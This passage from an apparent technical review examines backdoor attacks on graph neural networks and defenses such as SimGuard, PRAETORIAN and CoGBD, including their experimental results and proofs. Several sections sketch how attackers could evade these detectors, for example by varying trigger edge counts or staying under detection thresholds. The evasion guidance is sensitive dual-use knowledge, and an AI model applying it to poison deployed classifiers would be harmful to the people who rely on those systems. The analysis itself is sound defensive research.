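RIGBD looks only for victim nodes, while two later defenses also look for trigger nodes. SimGuard (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) flags nodes that are suspiciously similar to one another. PRAETORIAN (Yang and colleagues, May 2026) flags nodes that strongly affect their neighbors' predictions or whose features are unusually easy to predict from the nodes around them. Both defenses target properties that a working trigger cannot easily avoid, so the main question is what an attacker would have to give up to evade each defense.

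### How alike generated triggers are

Liu and colleagues measured how alike the triggers of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are. They looked only at trigger nodes with an edge to a victim, which they call trigger-bridge nodes. For each of the $n$ bridge nodes in an attack, they computed the average cosine similarity to all the others:

$$C_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j).$$

On Cora, UGBA's bridge nodes varied more than the near-copies that GTA and DPGBA produce, but they were still much more alike than clean nodes. They also resembled clean nodes throughout the graph, whereas a real paper in a citation network resembles little besides its neighbors. UGBA's penalty therefore reproduces homophily around the victim but not the variety of the graph.

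For a given attack and dataset, the bridge nodes also had nearly the same number of edges. On PubMed, all of GTA's and UGBA's bridge nodes had one edge and all of DPGBA's had three. Among Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, Liu and colleagues report variation only for UGBA on Cora, where bridge nodes averaged 2.7 edges with a variance of 0.45. A bridge node with one edge connects only to the victim, so the other two nodes of a three-node trigger contribute nothing.

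The triggers are probably this similar because nothing in the generators' objectives rewards variety. One pattern that works on every victim is also the easiest rule for the GNN to learn. DPGBA explicitly trains the embeddings of different triggered nodes to be similar.

### How SimGuard finds them

SimGuard has five steps:

1. Group the nodes by their features with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions.
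2. Flag every cluster whose nodes all have practically the same number of edges.
3. Train an autoencoder on the remaining nodes, and take the 10% with the lowest reconstruction error as a sample of clean nodes.
4. Score every node by its average distance from that sample, and flag the nodes above the largest gap in the scores.
5. Train a detector to separate the flagged nodes from the clean sample, and run it on new graphs at prediction.

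DBSCAN treats a node as part of a dense region if enough other nodes lie within a fixed radius, and it merges dense regions that touch. Liu and colleagues set the radius to 0.01 and the minimum to ten nodes, so only near-duplicates form a cluster. Step 2 counts edges because in some graphs, such as OGB-arxiv, many clean papers also have very similar features. Clean papers vary in their number of citations, so a cluster counts as a trigger only if the variance of its nodes' edge counts is below about 0.001.

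UGBA's triggers are too spread out for step 1 to catch reliably, which is why step 4 exists. For a node with features $\mathbf{x}$ and clean sample nodes $\mathbf{y}_1,\dots,\mathbf{y}_m$, the score is

$$G(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}_i\rVert_1}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf{y}_i\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Liu and colleagues call this the Canberra distance, although the usual Canberra distance divides feature by feature and then adds up the ratios. Either version picks up the length of a vector, which cosine similarity ignores. In the three-feature example, the aligned trigger (5, 5, 0.5) and the real neighbor (1, 0.8, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.99, as do the victim (1, 1, 0) and that neighbor. The distance is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.08 for the second.

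A sorted list of scores always has a largest gap, so step 4 flags at least one node even on an unattacked graph. Unlike PRAETORIAN, SimGuard doesn't check whether the scores form two separate groups.

Step 5 is necessary because removing every trigger from the training graph does not protect the model at prediction. Liu and colleagues prove this for GNNs without nonlinear functions. For example, suppose a GNN has one layer that takes a plain average. The victim (1, 1, 0) and its neighbor (1, 0.8, 0.1) add up to (2, 1.8, 0.1). The attacker wants the victim's average to equal that of some node in the target class, say (0, 0.2, 1). With one added node, the average covers three nodes, so the sum must be (0, 0.6, 3) and the new node needs features (−2, −1.2, 2.9). This equation always has a solution, whatever the model learned in training, so the attacker needs no backdoor. However, the resulting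 features can be extreme, or impossible if the data allow only 0 and 1.

The defender could repeat steps 1 to 4 on each new graph, but comparing all nodes with one another is slow, and a new graph may hold many triggers. So SimGuard trains a small network that gives every node an embedding, using contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same kind together and pushes different kinds apart. In each round it draws as many clean nodes as there are flagged ones, $m$, and minimizes

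$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\log\frac{q_i}{u_i}+\log\frac{q_i}{v_i}\right).$$

Here $u_i$ is large when clean nodes are close to each other, $v_i$ is large when flagged nodes are close to each other, and $q_i$ is large when the two groups are close. A classifier then uses the embeddings to label each new node as trigger or clean.

### What SimGuard catches

Liu and colleagues tested SimGuard against four attacks on six datasets, and it found every bridge node in the training graph in all 24 combinations. Its reported precision was between 93% and 100% in every combination except UGBA on PubMed, where the main detection table gives 10%. The appendix gives 100% for the same test, and UGBA runs on PubMed with 20 to 320 triggers also gave 100%, so the 10% is most likely a typo for 100%.

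The paper slightly overstates precision as consistently above 95%. It was 93% for SBA on Flickr and 83% for DPGBA on PubMed, where there were only 20 triggers. That 83% corresponds to just four clean nodes wrongly flagged, whereas OD at its 3% cutoff deletes hundreds of clean nodes on the same graph.

With SimGuard, the ASR was below 10% in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was DPGBA on Flickr, where the ASR was 86.1%, compared with 87.1% without a defense, even though the detector found every trigger in the unseen graph with a precision of 99.8%.

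These figures make sense if a clean model already assigns most Flickr nodes to the class that DPGBA targeted. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result with a mixed attack. Classifiers reach only about 46% accuracy on Flickr, and a weak classifier often assigns most nodes to one common class. For this explanation to hold, the other three attacks, which ended at 0% on Flickr, must have targeted a different class. That is plausible, since Liu and colleagues took each attack's settings from its own paper, and DPGBA's remaining ASR also differs from the others' on most of the other datasets. If so, we can learn little about SimGuard from the 86.1% or about the attack from the 87.1%.

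Liu and colleagues varied SimGuard's DBSCAN radius from 0.01 to 0.2 and its minimum cluster size from 2 to 15. Recall stayed at 100%, but precision was much lower with small minimum sizes because a few clean nodes also have near-duplicates.

### An attacker who varies the triggers

An attacker could try to evade SimGuard by making the triggers less similar to each other. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on trigger similarity to the attack's loss, with a weight $\beta$ of 1, 25 or 50, on Cora, PubMed and Physics (the co-authorship network). In eight of the nine runs, SimGuard reduced the ASR to 5.7% or less. In the ninth, on Cora with $\beta=25$, the ASR only fell from 99.6% to 81.8%. That is hard to reconcile with the same run's other results, in which SimGuard found 96.8% of the triggers and, by the paper's own measure of recovery, restored 94.8% of the attacked nodes.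 Either the 81.8% is an error or the attack succeeded in a way that these measures miss.

Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot easily remove the similarity between triggers. The penalty sometimes weakened the attack, as on Cora with $\beta=50$, where the ASR without a defense was only 59.4%. In other runs, the triggers split into smaller clusters but stayed similar within each. The experiment shows that this penalty failed to diversify the triggers, but not that SimGuard would catch diverse ones. Liu and colleagues also argue that a generator trained on one graph cannot guarantee variety on a graph it has not seen, though they expect that stronger generative models could change this.

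An attacker may be able to evade SimGuard more easily by varying the edge counts. If an attacker uses 565 identical triggers on OGB-arxiv and gives one of them an extra edge, the variance of the cluster's edge counts rises from 0 to about 0.0018, which is above the threshold of 0.001. Under the rule as stated, the whole cluster then passes. SimGuard would have to rely on the distance score, which may miss DPGBA's triggers because DPGBA trains them to resemble clean nodes. Liu and colleagues varied the number of connecting edges from one to three, but gave every trigger in a run the same number. A looser threshold would help but would flag more clean clusters.

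### Why a trigger needs influence

To change a victim node's prediction, a trigger needs enough influence to outweigh the node's real neighbors. Yang and colleagues argue that the attacker can concentrate this influence in a few nodes or spread it over several nodes that work together, and that each choice leaves a trace.

They make the argument precise with a device from cooperative game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which splits the effect of a group into what its members do alone and what they add by acting together. Suppose that attaching trigger node $a$ alone raises the victim's score for the target class by 1, attaching $b$ alone also raises it by 1, and attaching both raises it by 5. The individual effects account for 2 and the joint effect for 3. For a trigger $\mathcal{T}$ of any size, the total change in the victim's output is

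$$\Delta(\mathcal{T})=EI(\mathcal{T})+IC(\mathcal{T}),$$

where $EI$ (external influence) is the sum of the individual effects and $IC$ (internal correlation) is the sum of all joint ones. If a successful trigger has to change the output by at least $\Theta$, then $EI$ or $IC$ must be at least $\Theta/2$ in size. If both were smaller, their sum could not reach $\Theta$.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' claim that spreading influence thinly necessarily strengthens the joint effect. It bounds the total of the individual effects, so no single node has to stand out. For example, a hundred trigger nodes that each contribute 1% of the change, with no joint effect, satisfy the theorem through $EI$, while each node looks harmless.

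Computing the exact quantities would also require testing every subset of a trigger, so PRAETORIAN uses two proxies that are fast enough to compute for every node. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### The two scores and how PRAETORIAN combines them

The internal-correlation score measures how well a node's surroundings predict its features. PRAETORIAN trains a masked autoencoder, which hides the features of a random 10% of nodes and learns to rebuild them from the rest of the graph. The loss for node $i$ is $(1-\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}'_i))^3$, where $\mathbf{x}'_i$ is the rebuilt vector. After training, PRAETORIAN hides one node at a time and takes

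$$S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(i)}.$$

The exponent exaggerates differences. A node rebuilt with a cosine similarity of 0.5 has a loss of 0.125 and a score of 8, while one rebuilt with a cosine similarity of 0.9 has a loss of 0.001 and a score of 1,000. The similarity among triggers that SimGuard exploits probably raises the scores of trigger nodes further, since the autoencoder's input contains the same pattern once per victim. The score measures how predictable the features are, which is related but not identical to the joint effect in the theorem.

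For the external-influence score, PRAETORIAN trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, masks the features of one node and measures how far its neighbors' predictions move:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\Big(\text{KL}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p_j)+\text{JS}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p_j)\Big).$$

Here $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are neighbor $j$'s predictions before and after the masking, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69. In the simple model used to explain RIGBD, masking a lone trigger node moves the victim's probability for the target class from 0.88 to 0.12. The KL term is 1.52 and the JS term is 0.33, so a trigger node whose only neighbor is the victim scores 1.85. If it also has edges to two other trigger nodes whose predictions don't change, its score, an average over neighbors, drops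 to 0.62. If three trigger nodes connect to the same victim, masking one of them changes little, just as deleting one of three trigger edges did.

To combine the scores, PRAETORIAN runs its detection once with each. If a run finds $N_v$ suspected victims and $N_t$ suspected trigger nodes, the score gets the weight $w=N_vN_t$:

$$S(i)=w_{\text{int}}\,S_{\text{int}}(i)+w_{\text{ext}}\,S_{\text{ext}}(i).$$

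A score that flags no nodes gets no weight. On PubMed, weighting the scores equally would have cut recall for SBA's victims from 91.5% to 31%, and for DPGBA's from 100% to 50.5%. The rule's weakness is that it gives more weight to scores that flag many nodes, whether or not those nodes are poisoned.

The combined score marks trigger nodes, but finding the target class requires the victims' labels. PRAETORIAN therefore raises the scores to at least the third power and spreads them along the graph's edges for as many steps as the GNN has layers, so that each victim receives the score of its trigger. It leaves out edges between labeled nodes, which would spread high scores among clean nodes. It picks out the victims with the cutoff rules described for RIGBD's ranking, then searches their surroundings and selects as trigger nodes those that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring victim.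 PRAETORIAN removes the victims and trigger nodes from the training graph and also uses them to train the model away from the target class, as a later section explains.

All this takes time, because PRAETORIAN masks nodes individually. Computing the scores took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv.

### Results, and each score alone

Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, with five runs for each of the 16 settings. It reduced the average ASR from 85.0% to 0.55%, and the highest ASR with the defense was 3.7%, for UGBA on PubMed. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, 0.62 percentage points below a model trained on the clean graph, but the loss was larger in some settings. On Cora under GTA, accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 83.6% for the clean model, although the undefended model did no better.

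PRAETORIAN found 94.6% of victims and 91.2% of trigger nodes, with precision above 98% for both. Recall was lowest on PubMed, where it found only 70% of SBA's trigger nodes and 76% of GTA's. Yang and colleagues explain that the nodes in these triggers were often not connected to each other, so only one of them was linked to the victim, and that some victims already belonged to the target class. Both facts were used to design an adaptive attack.

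They also ran the defense with one score at a time. The table gives the ASR for each attack, averaged here over the four datasets.

| Attack | No defense | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 53.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| GTA | 96.5% | 44.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| UGBA | 96.2% | 14.1% | 26.6% | 1.2% |
| DPGBA | 93.4% | 1.0% | 57.9% | 0.6% |

The individual results behind the averages are close to all or nothing. On OGB-arxiv, internal correlation alone found none of GTA's victims and left an ASR of 96.0%, while external influence alone found none of DPGBA's and left an ASR of 92.7%. GTA's triggers there act through a single node with a large effect. DPGBA's are small groups in which every node connects to every other and to the victim, so masking one node leaves the rest in place.

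UGBA fits this account on PubMed but not on OGB-arxiv. Yang and colleagues class UGBA, like GTA, as an attack that uses a single influential node. Yet on OGB-arxiv, filtering by external influence alone left an ASR of 99.1%, while filtering by internal correlation alone left 0.2%. The same attack probably builds different triggers on different graphs. The best argument for using both scores is that a defender cannot know in advance which one will work.

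### Adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues designed five attacks with knowledge of the defense. The most instructive one weakens both scores. Its trigger is a single node, which leaves no group for the autoencoder to detect. Its victim nodes already belong to the target class, so their predictions hardly change when PRAETORIAN masks the trigger. The researchers built versions of this attack from UGBA, DPGBA and the two combined.

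| Base attack | Victims | ASR, no defense | ASR, PRAETORIAN | Victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | 10 | 53.7% | 18.1% | 28% |
| DPGBA | 40 | 67.0% | 0.4% | 61% |
| UGBA | 10 | 92.2% | 6.8% | 84% |
| UGBA | 40 | 93.7% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Both | 10 | 21.6% | 13.9% | 20% |
| Both | 40 | 31.7% | 6.9% | 54% |

The highest ASR after the defense was 18.1%. Adding victims or trigger nodes strengthened the attack but also made it easier to detect. The maximum was low partly because the attacks were weak. The combined version was the hardest to detect, and PRAETORIAN lowered its ASR by less than eight points, but that attack succeeded on only a fifth of test nodes even without the defense. The test does not show how well PRAETORIAN would work against a trigger that is equally hard to detect but much more effective.

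The second notable attack modifies SBA. It uses victims of the target class, connects every trigger node to its victim, and adds random noise whose standard deviation is 30 times that of the original features. The noise makes the trigger nodes unpredictable, and there are so many of them that removing any one has little effect. This is close to the case of many small influences that the theorem leaves open.

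On Cora, the ASR under PRAETORIAN passed 80% only with at least 80 victims or with very large triggers, and clean accuracy then fell by at least 10 points on average. Yang and colleagues report this trade-off in their abstract, but in the appendix they give a smaller loss of "at least 2%" for PubMed, where the attack needed around 640 victims or 50 trigger nodes per victim. They acknowledge there that such attacks can bypass the defense, but say that a simple check of each node's edge count would expose them.

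The difference between the two graphs is probably due to their size. Ten victims with 50 trigger nodes each add 500 noisy nodes to a Cora training graph of about 2,170, so accuracy is almost bound to fall. The same 500 nodes would be 0.4% of OGB-arxiv's training graph. The attacker might need more of them there, but the loss in accuracy would probably be less than 10 points, though Yang and colleagues did not run the noise attack on a graph of that size. The edge count is a better defense for citation graphs, where a paper with 50 new neighbors stands out, than for social networks, where many accounts gain that many.

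The other three attacks failed to raise the ASR above 3%:

- **Copying the defense.** The attacker trains DPGBA's generator against PRAETORIAN's own model. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped detection at first, but the third did not, and spreading the scores exposed the rest. The ASR fell from 98.1% to 0%. Clean accuracy was only 68.1% afterwards, however, so an attacker who merely wanted to damage the model would have succeeded.
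- **Weak triggers in training, strong ones at prediction.** The attacker removes trigger nodes at random from the training graph and shrinks the features of those that remain. PRAETORIAN found between 65% and 100% of victims, and the ASR was 0% in all five settings.
- **Several target classes at once.** PRAETORIAN groups high-scoring victims by label, so it treats each target class separately. The ASR was 0% for DPGBA and 2.2% for UGBA.

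### Attacks that neither defense has faced

The one-node attack on correctly labeled victims adapts methods that assume false labels. Yang and colleagues knew of two attacks designed for correct labels but found no public code for them. Two months before their paper, *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) introduced a stronger one, BA-Logic. In its tests with correct labels on four datasets, BA-Logic reached ASRs of 95% to 100%, while UGBA and DPGBA reached 59% to 72%.

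They trace the difference to what the model learns. When a victim's label is correct, the model can predict it from the victim's real neighbors and doesn't need to rely on the trigger. BA-Logic therefore picks victims in the target class that a clean model classifies with low confidence. It then trains the generator so that the trigger nodes are more important to the prediction than the real neighbors by a set margin. A node's importance is the size of the gradient of the target-class score with respect to its features. A cosine penalty like UGBA's keeps the triggers similar to their victims.

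It is hard to predict how well PRAETORIAN would do against BA-Logic. BA-Logic maximizes the trigger's importance, which is roughly what the external-influence score measures, and masking the trigger of an uncertain victim could well change its prediction. However, RIGBD relies on a similar change, and BA-Logic kept an ASR of 93.2% against it on OGB-arxiv, where the adapted UGBA and DPGBA were below 0.2%. SimGuard does not use labels, so its success would depend on whether BA-Logic's triggers resemble one another, which Zhang, Ma and Dai do not report.

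Very small attacks are another gap. PRAETORIAN ignores any label that fewer than five high-scoring nodes share, and neither paper tested attacks with fewer than ten victims. A backdoor with four victims would probably be weak on most graphs, but an attacker who knows the threshold could stay below it to avoid detection.

Neither defense has been tested on triggers made of existing nodes, as in the DTGBA attack on GraphCLIP. Real nodes differ from one another, have varied numbers of edges and were not produced by a common generator. Some are also influential for good reasons. Yang and colleagues warn that their scores could flag hubs and members of unusual minorities, and that the model would then unlearn legitimate patterns.

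Other attacks add no nodes. Liu and colleagues put attacks that alter existing nodes' features outside the scope of SimGuard, reasoning that an attacker on a social network can create accounts more easily than edit other people's. Yang and colleagues tested only triggers with added nodes. But Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, had already built a backdoor by copying a few feature values into nodes of the target class, without changing edges or labels. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) changes only labels during training, so the poisoned graph contains no trigger to cluster or mask.

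Few papers had responded to SimGuard or PRAETORIAN by late 2026. *BadGCL* (2026), a November paper on backdoors in systems that learn from a series of graphs, tests its attack against OD, RIGBD and three other defenses, but not against these two. One of its results is still relevant to both. The attack includes a term that keeps the trigger's edges from being dense or unusual, and removing that term consistently made the attack easier to stop, especially for RIGBD. PRAETORIAN's internal-correlation score is best at finding tightly connected triggers like DPGBA's, and attackers now have a tested way to avoid building them.

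## Triggers hidden in node features, with no added edges

An attacker can also write the trigger into the victim node's own features and leave the graph's structure unchanged. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, and Prune, OD and RIGBD all failed to stop it.

Such an attack is more realistic when the attacker controls the victim node. For example, a fraudster who wants a detector to pass their own account can edit their own profile. Zhang and colleagues left the attack out of RIGBD's scope because, like SimGuard's designers, they judged that an attacker on a social network can create fake accounts more easily than edit other people's. This holds when the target is someone else's account.

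An attacker cannot change some of a node's features. Ding and colleagues note, for example, that a participant in a financial network cannot rewrite their credit record. SPEAR therefore changes at most 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever is greater. This limit is about 29 of Cora's 1,443 features, 10 of PubMed's 500 and 5 of OGB-arxiv's 128.

### How SPEAR builds its trigger

The attacker prepares the poisoned graph in three steps:

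1. **Choose the victims.** The attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph and, within each predicted class, picks the unlabeled nodes whose predictions are least certain. If a node's features point clearly to its true class, they work against the trigger.
2. **Choose the features.** The attacker estimates how much each feature helps the GCN, by averaging the drop in loss from adding that feature to different subsets of the others. SPEAR uses the most helpful features that the attacker is able to change. They are the same for every victim, so the model sees the trigger in a consistent place.
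3. **Choose the values.** A small generator network receives a summary of the victim's neighborhood and outputs an amount to add to each chosen feature. It trains against a surrogate GCN, as UGBA's generator does.

The loss for SPEAR's generator includes a term meant to keep the altered feature vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the original. However, the formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so minimizing it would push the two vectors apart. SPEAR has no hard limit on how far a feature can move.

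SPEAR's ASR stayed above 89% on PubMed and OGB-arxiv when the attacker poisoned only 0.05% of the training nodes, about eight nodes on PubMed. The attack also remained highly effective on OGB-arxiv when it altered a single feature. When Ding and colleagues barred the attacks from using 95% of the features, SPEAR still reached an ASR of 95.2% on OGB-arxiv, while UGBA reached 69.6%. Locking the most sensitive attributes therefore provides little defense.

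### Why the earlier defenses fail

Pan and colleagues tested SPEAR at the larger victim budgets, from 40 on Cora to 565 on OGB-arxiv. The table gives SPEAR's ASR under each defense.

| Defense | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 92.8% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Prune | 99.6% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| OD | 99.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 72.6% |
| RIGBD | 62.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

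Ding and colleagues got similar results in their own tests, which leave out Flickr, with an ASR between 88.9% and 98.7% under these three defenses. The results differ most for RIGBD on Cora, where they measured 91.6%.

Prune has no trigger edge to cut, so the edges it removes around a victim lead to real neighbors, whose messages dilute the trigger. If a victim and its four neighbors all have four edges, a GCN layer gives the victim's own features a weight of 1/5. If Prune removes two of the victim's edges, that weight rises to about 1/3. This may be why SPEAR did slightly better with Prune than with no defense on three of the four datasets.

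SPEAR injects no nodes for OD to remove, so the victims are the only nodes worth flagging. Flagging them would not help much in Pan and colleagues' version of OD, which cuts outliers' edges but keeps the nodes. A flagged victim would keep its altered features and false label, and the model could still learn to connect the two. Pan and colleagues do not report how many of SPEAR's victims OD found, so it is unclear whether OD missed them or detected them to no effect.

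RIGBD fails against SPEAR because dropping edges shifts the predictions of victim nodes no more than those of clean nodes. RIGBD's detection model has no self-connections, so with two layers a victim's own features reach its prediction only by passing to a neighbor and back. Each of the victim's edges carries the trigger this way, so if a round drops five of ten edges, the other five still carry it.

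PRAETORIAN, which Yang and colleagues tested only on added nodes, would probably also work poorly against SPEAR. Its external-influence score measures changes in the neighbors' predictions, but SPEAR's trigger mainly affects the node that carries it.

### The homophily gap

Pan and colleagues looked for something that added nodes and altered features have in common. They settled on feature-based homophily, which measures how closely a node matches its neighbors. SPEAR changes a victim's features but not those around it, so the two should match less well. Their measurements on the poisoned graphs were:

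| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| SPEAR's victims | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The large gap in cosine similarity on OGB-arxiv suggests that SPEAR's edits there are large. Suppose a victim node's cosine similarity to its neighborhood's mean feature vector starts at the clean average of 0.81, and the added values are at right angles to that mean. To bring the similarity down to 0.09, the altered vector must be about nine times as long as the original. With only five features to change, each would have to change a lot.

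The gap is almost zero on Flickr and modest on Cora. The attack may not account for all of the gap on Cora, because SPEAR picks nodes that are hard for a GCN to classify, and such nodes may resemble their neighbors less even before the attack.

### How CoGBD scores nodes

Pan and colleagues turned this idea into a defense, CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense), in May 2026. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph, with a two-layer GCN as the encoder and two decoders. One decoder rebuilds the node's features $\mathbf{x}_i$, and the other rebuilds $\mathbf{m}_i$, the combined features of its neighbors. Each node's score is its share of the training loss:

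$$e_i=\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{m}_i-\hat{\mathbf{m}}_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{m}}_i\rVert^2.$$

Hats mark the rebuilt vectors. The node term, $\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\rVert^2$, is the feature error that OD also uses. The neighborhood term, weighted by $\alpha$, is large when a node's neighborhood is unusual. The homophily term, weighted by $\beta$, compares the node with the rebuilt neighborhood.

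The neighborhood and homophily terms pull $\hat{\mathbf{m}}_i$ in two directions, toward the real neighborhood and toward the node. If those are far apart, no value of $\hat{\mathbf{m}}_i$ satisfies both. The best compromise still leaves an error of

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{m}_i\rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared distance when both weights are 1. OD's autoencoder can learn to rebuild a trigger that repeats often enough, but no amount of training can bring CoGBD's score below this floor. CoGBD also skips rebuilding the adjacency matrix, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges.

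CoGBD then flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. It treats unlabeled flagged nodes as suspected trigger nodes and cuts their edges. It treats labeled flagged nodes as suspected victims, keeps them in the graph and trains the classifier to be less confident in their labels (see the next section).

Most of the flagged nodes are clean. On OGB-arxiv, the flagged 3% of the training graph is about 4,060 nodes and SPEAR has 565 victims, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes are false alarms. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that precision can be low and rely on the training stage to limit the damage.

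### What CoGBD stops

The table gives the ASR under CoGBD, followed by the share of victims it found.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.0% / 100% | 0.9% / 76% | 0.0% / 97% | 0.0% / 100% |
| UGBA | 0.0% / 80% | 1.1% / 89% | 0.0% / 100% | 2.9% / 91% |
| DPGBA | 0.0% / 74% | 0.0% / 78% | 0.0% / 86% | 0.1% / 86% |
| SPEAR | 0.0% / 100% | 7.3% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% |

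The highest ASR, 7.3% for SPEAR on PubMed, is far below the 33% that random guessing would give there.

The recall figures are less stable than the ASRs. For UGBA on OGB-arxiv with 565 victims, recall is 91.3% in the main results but 65.6% in a separate test of attack budgets. Pan and colleagues do not explain the difference. CoGBD also detected a smaller share of SPEAR's victims as their number increased, finding 99% of 113 but only 77% of 1,017, and the ASR rose from 0.06% to 3.9%.

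When an attack adds trigger nodes, CoGBD can stop it without finding any victims. When Pan and colleagues flagged only 1% of the nodes on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD found none of UGBA's victims, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% because it had found every trigger node and cut its edges. SPEAR adds no trigger nodes, so CoGBD has to find the victims themselves. Flagging more nodes is not always safer, since flagging 10% let GTA's ASR rise to 24.4%.

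It is tempting to credit these results to the homophily gap, but the evidence for SPEAR points elsewhere. CoGBD found all of SPEAR's victims on Flickr, where the gap is only 0.01. Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the defense one at a time on OGB-arxiv, with these ASRs:

| Version of CoGBD | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without the node term | 0.0% | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
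| Without the neighborhood term | 0.1% | 42.7% | 78.5% | 0.7% |
| Without the homophily term | 23.0% | 54.2% | 79.3% | 0.0% |

The homophily term is essential against DPGBA and UGBA but makes no difference against SPEAR, the attack that motivated the defense. A likely explanation is that SPEAR's edits are large. Pan and colleagues measured homophily with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, but all three terms of the score are squared distances, so a feature vector with a few extreme values produces a large error in any of them.

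### Must an effective attack lower homophily?

Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that under any effective graph backdoor attack, poisoned nodes have lower feature-based homophily on average than clean nodes. If this held without conditions, no effective attack could evade a homophily test.

The proof uses a GNN without nonlinear functions and takes the inner product as the similarity. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction in feature space that raises the target class's score relative to the other classes, $\mathbf{m}$ the average of the victim's neighbors and $\Delta$ the change that the attacker makes to the victim's features. An effective attack needs $\mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta>0$. Pan and colleagues assume that neighbors point away from the target class on average, so $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{m}<0$. They then split the change into a part along $\mathbf{g}$ and a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ at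 right angles to it, $\Delta=\lambda\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{r}$ with $\lambda>0$. The victim's homophily changes by

$$\Delta\cdot\mathbf{m}=\lambda\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{m}.$$

The part along $\mathbf{g}$ is negative. For the remainder, they assume that $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{m}$ is at most zero on average, arguing that a rational attacker has no incentive to use $\mathbf{r}$ to match the neighbors. But an attacker who expects a homophily test does have that incentive.

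In the three-feature example, the victim is (1, 1, 0), its one neighbor is (1, 0.8, 0.1), and the model averages the two. Let $\mathbf{g}=(1,-3,0)$, and suppose the model chooses the target class when the average's score, its inner product with $\mathbf{g}$, is above zero. The clean average, (1, 0.9, 0.05), scores −1.7. If the attacker raises the victim's first feature to 5, the average becomes (3, 0.9, 0.05) and scores 0.3, so the attack succeeds. The neighbor's own score is still negative, with $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{m}=-1.4$. Yet the inner product between victim and neighbor rises from 1.8 to 5.8, and their cosine similarity falls only from 0.99 to 0.89.

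Much of the result also depends on other assumptions. Pan and colleagues assume that clean nodes have at least the average homophily of the whole graph. Since every node is either clean or poisoned, this already implies that the average homophily of poisoned nodes is no higher than that of clean ones. For triggers made of added nodes, they assume directly that the attack lowers homophily by some margin. When the victims already belong to the target class, as in clean-label attacks, their neighbors tend to point toward that class, so the assumption that $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{m}<0$ is likely to fail.

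CoGBD holds up better than the theorem. In the example, the squared distance between victim and neighbor rises from 0.05 to 16.05. When both weights are 1, this raises the lower bound on the victim's score from 0.025 to about 8, and CoGBD would probably flag the victim. An attacker seriously trying to evade CoGBD would add a penalty on this distance to SPEAR's generator, which already receives a summary of the neighborhood. The victims' scores would only have to stay below those of the highest-scoring 3% of nodes. This is probably easier on Cora, where clean nodes already differ a lot from their neighbors, than on OGB-arxiv.

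Pan and colleagues did not try such an attack, so it is unknown how much ASR the attacker would lose. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that researchers almost never test a defense against attackers who know how it works.

### Other defenses against feature triggers

Pan and colleagues call CoGBD the first universal graph backdoor defense, but at least two earlier defenses also target both structural and feature triggers. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the finding that a model's loss on victims falls early in training, whichever kind of trigger is used. This signal requires no assumption about what a trigger looks like, but it weakens as the early drop in loss gradually spreads to nearby clean nodes, until the two groups overlap.

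Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A2GBD*, published in April 2026, train an agent by reinforcement learning to repair suspicious nodes one step at a time. (Liu also worked on SPEAR.) The agent can cut edges, soften the model's confidence or blend a node's features with the average of its neighbors:

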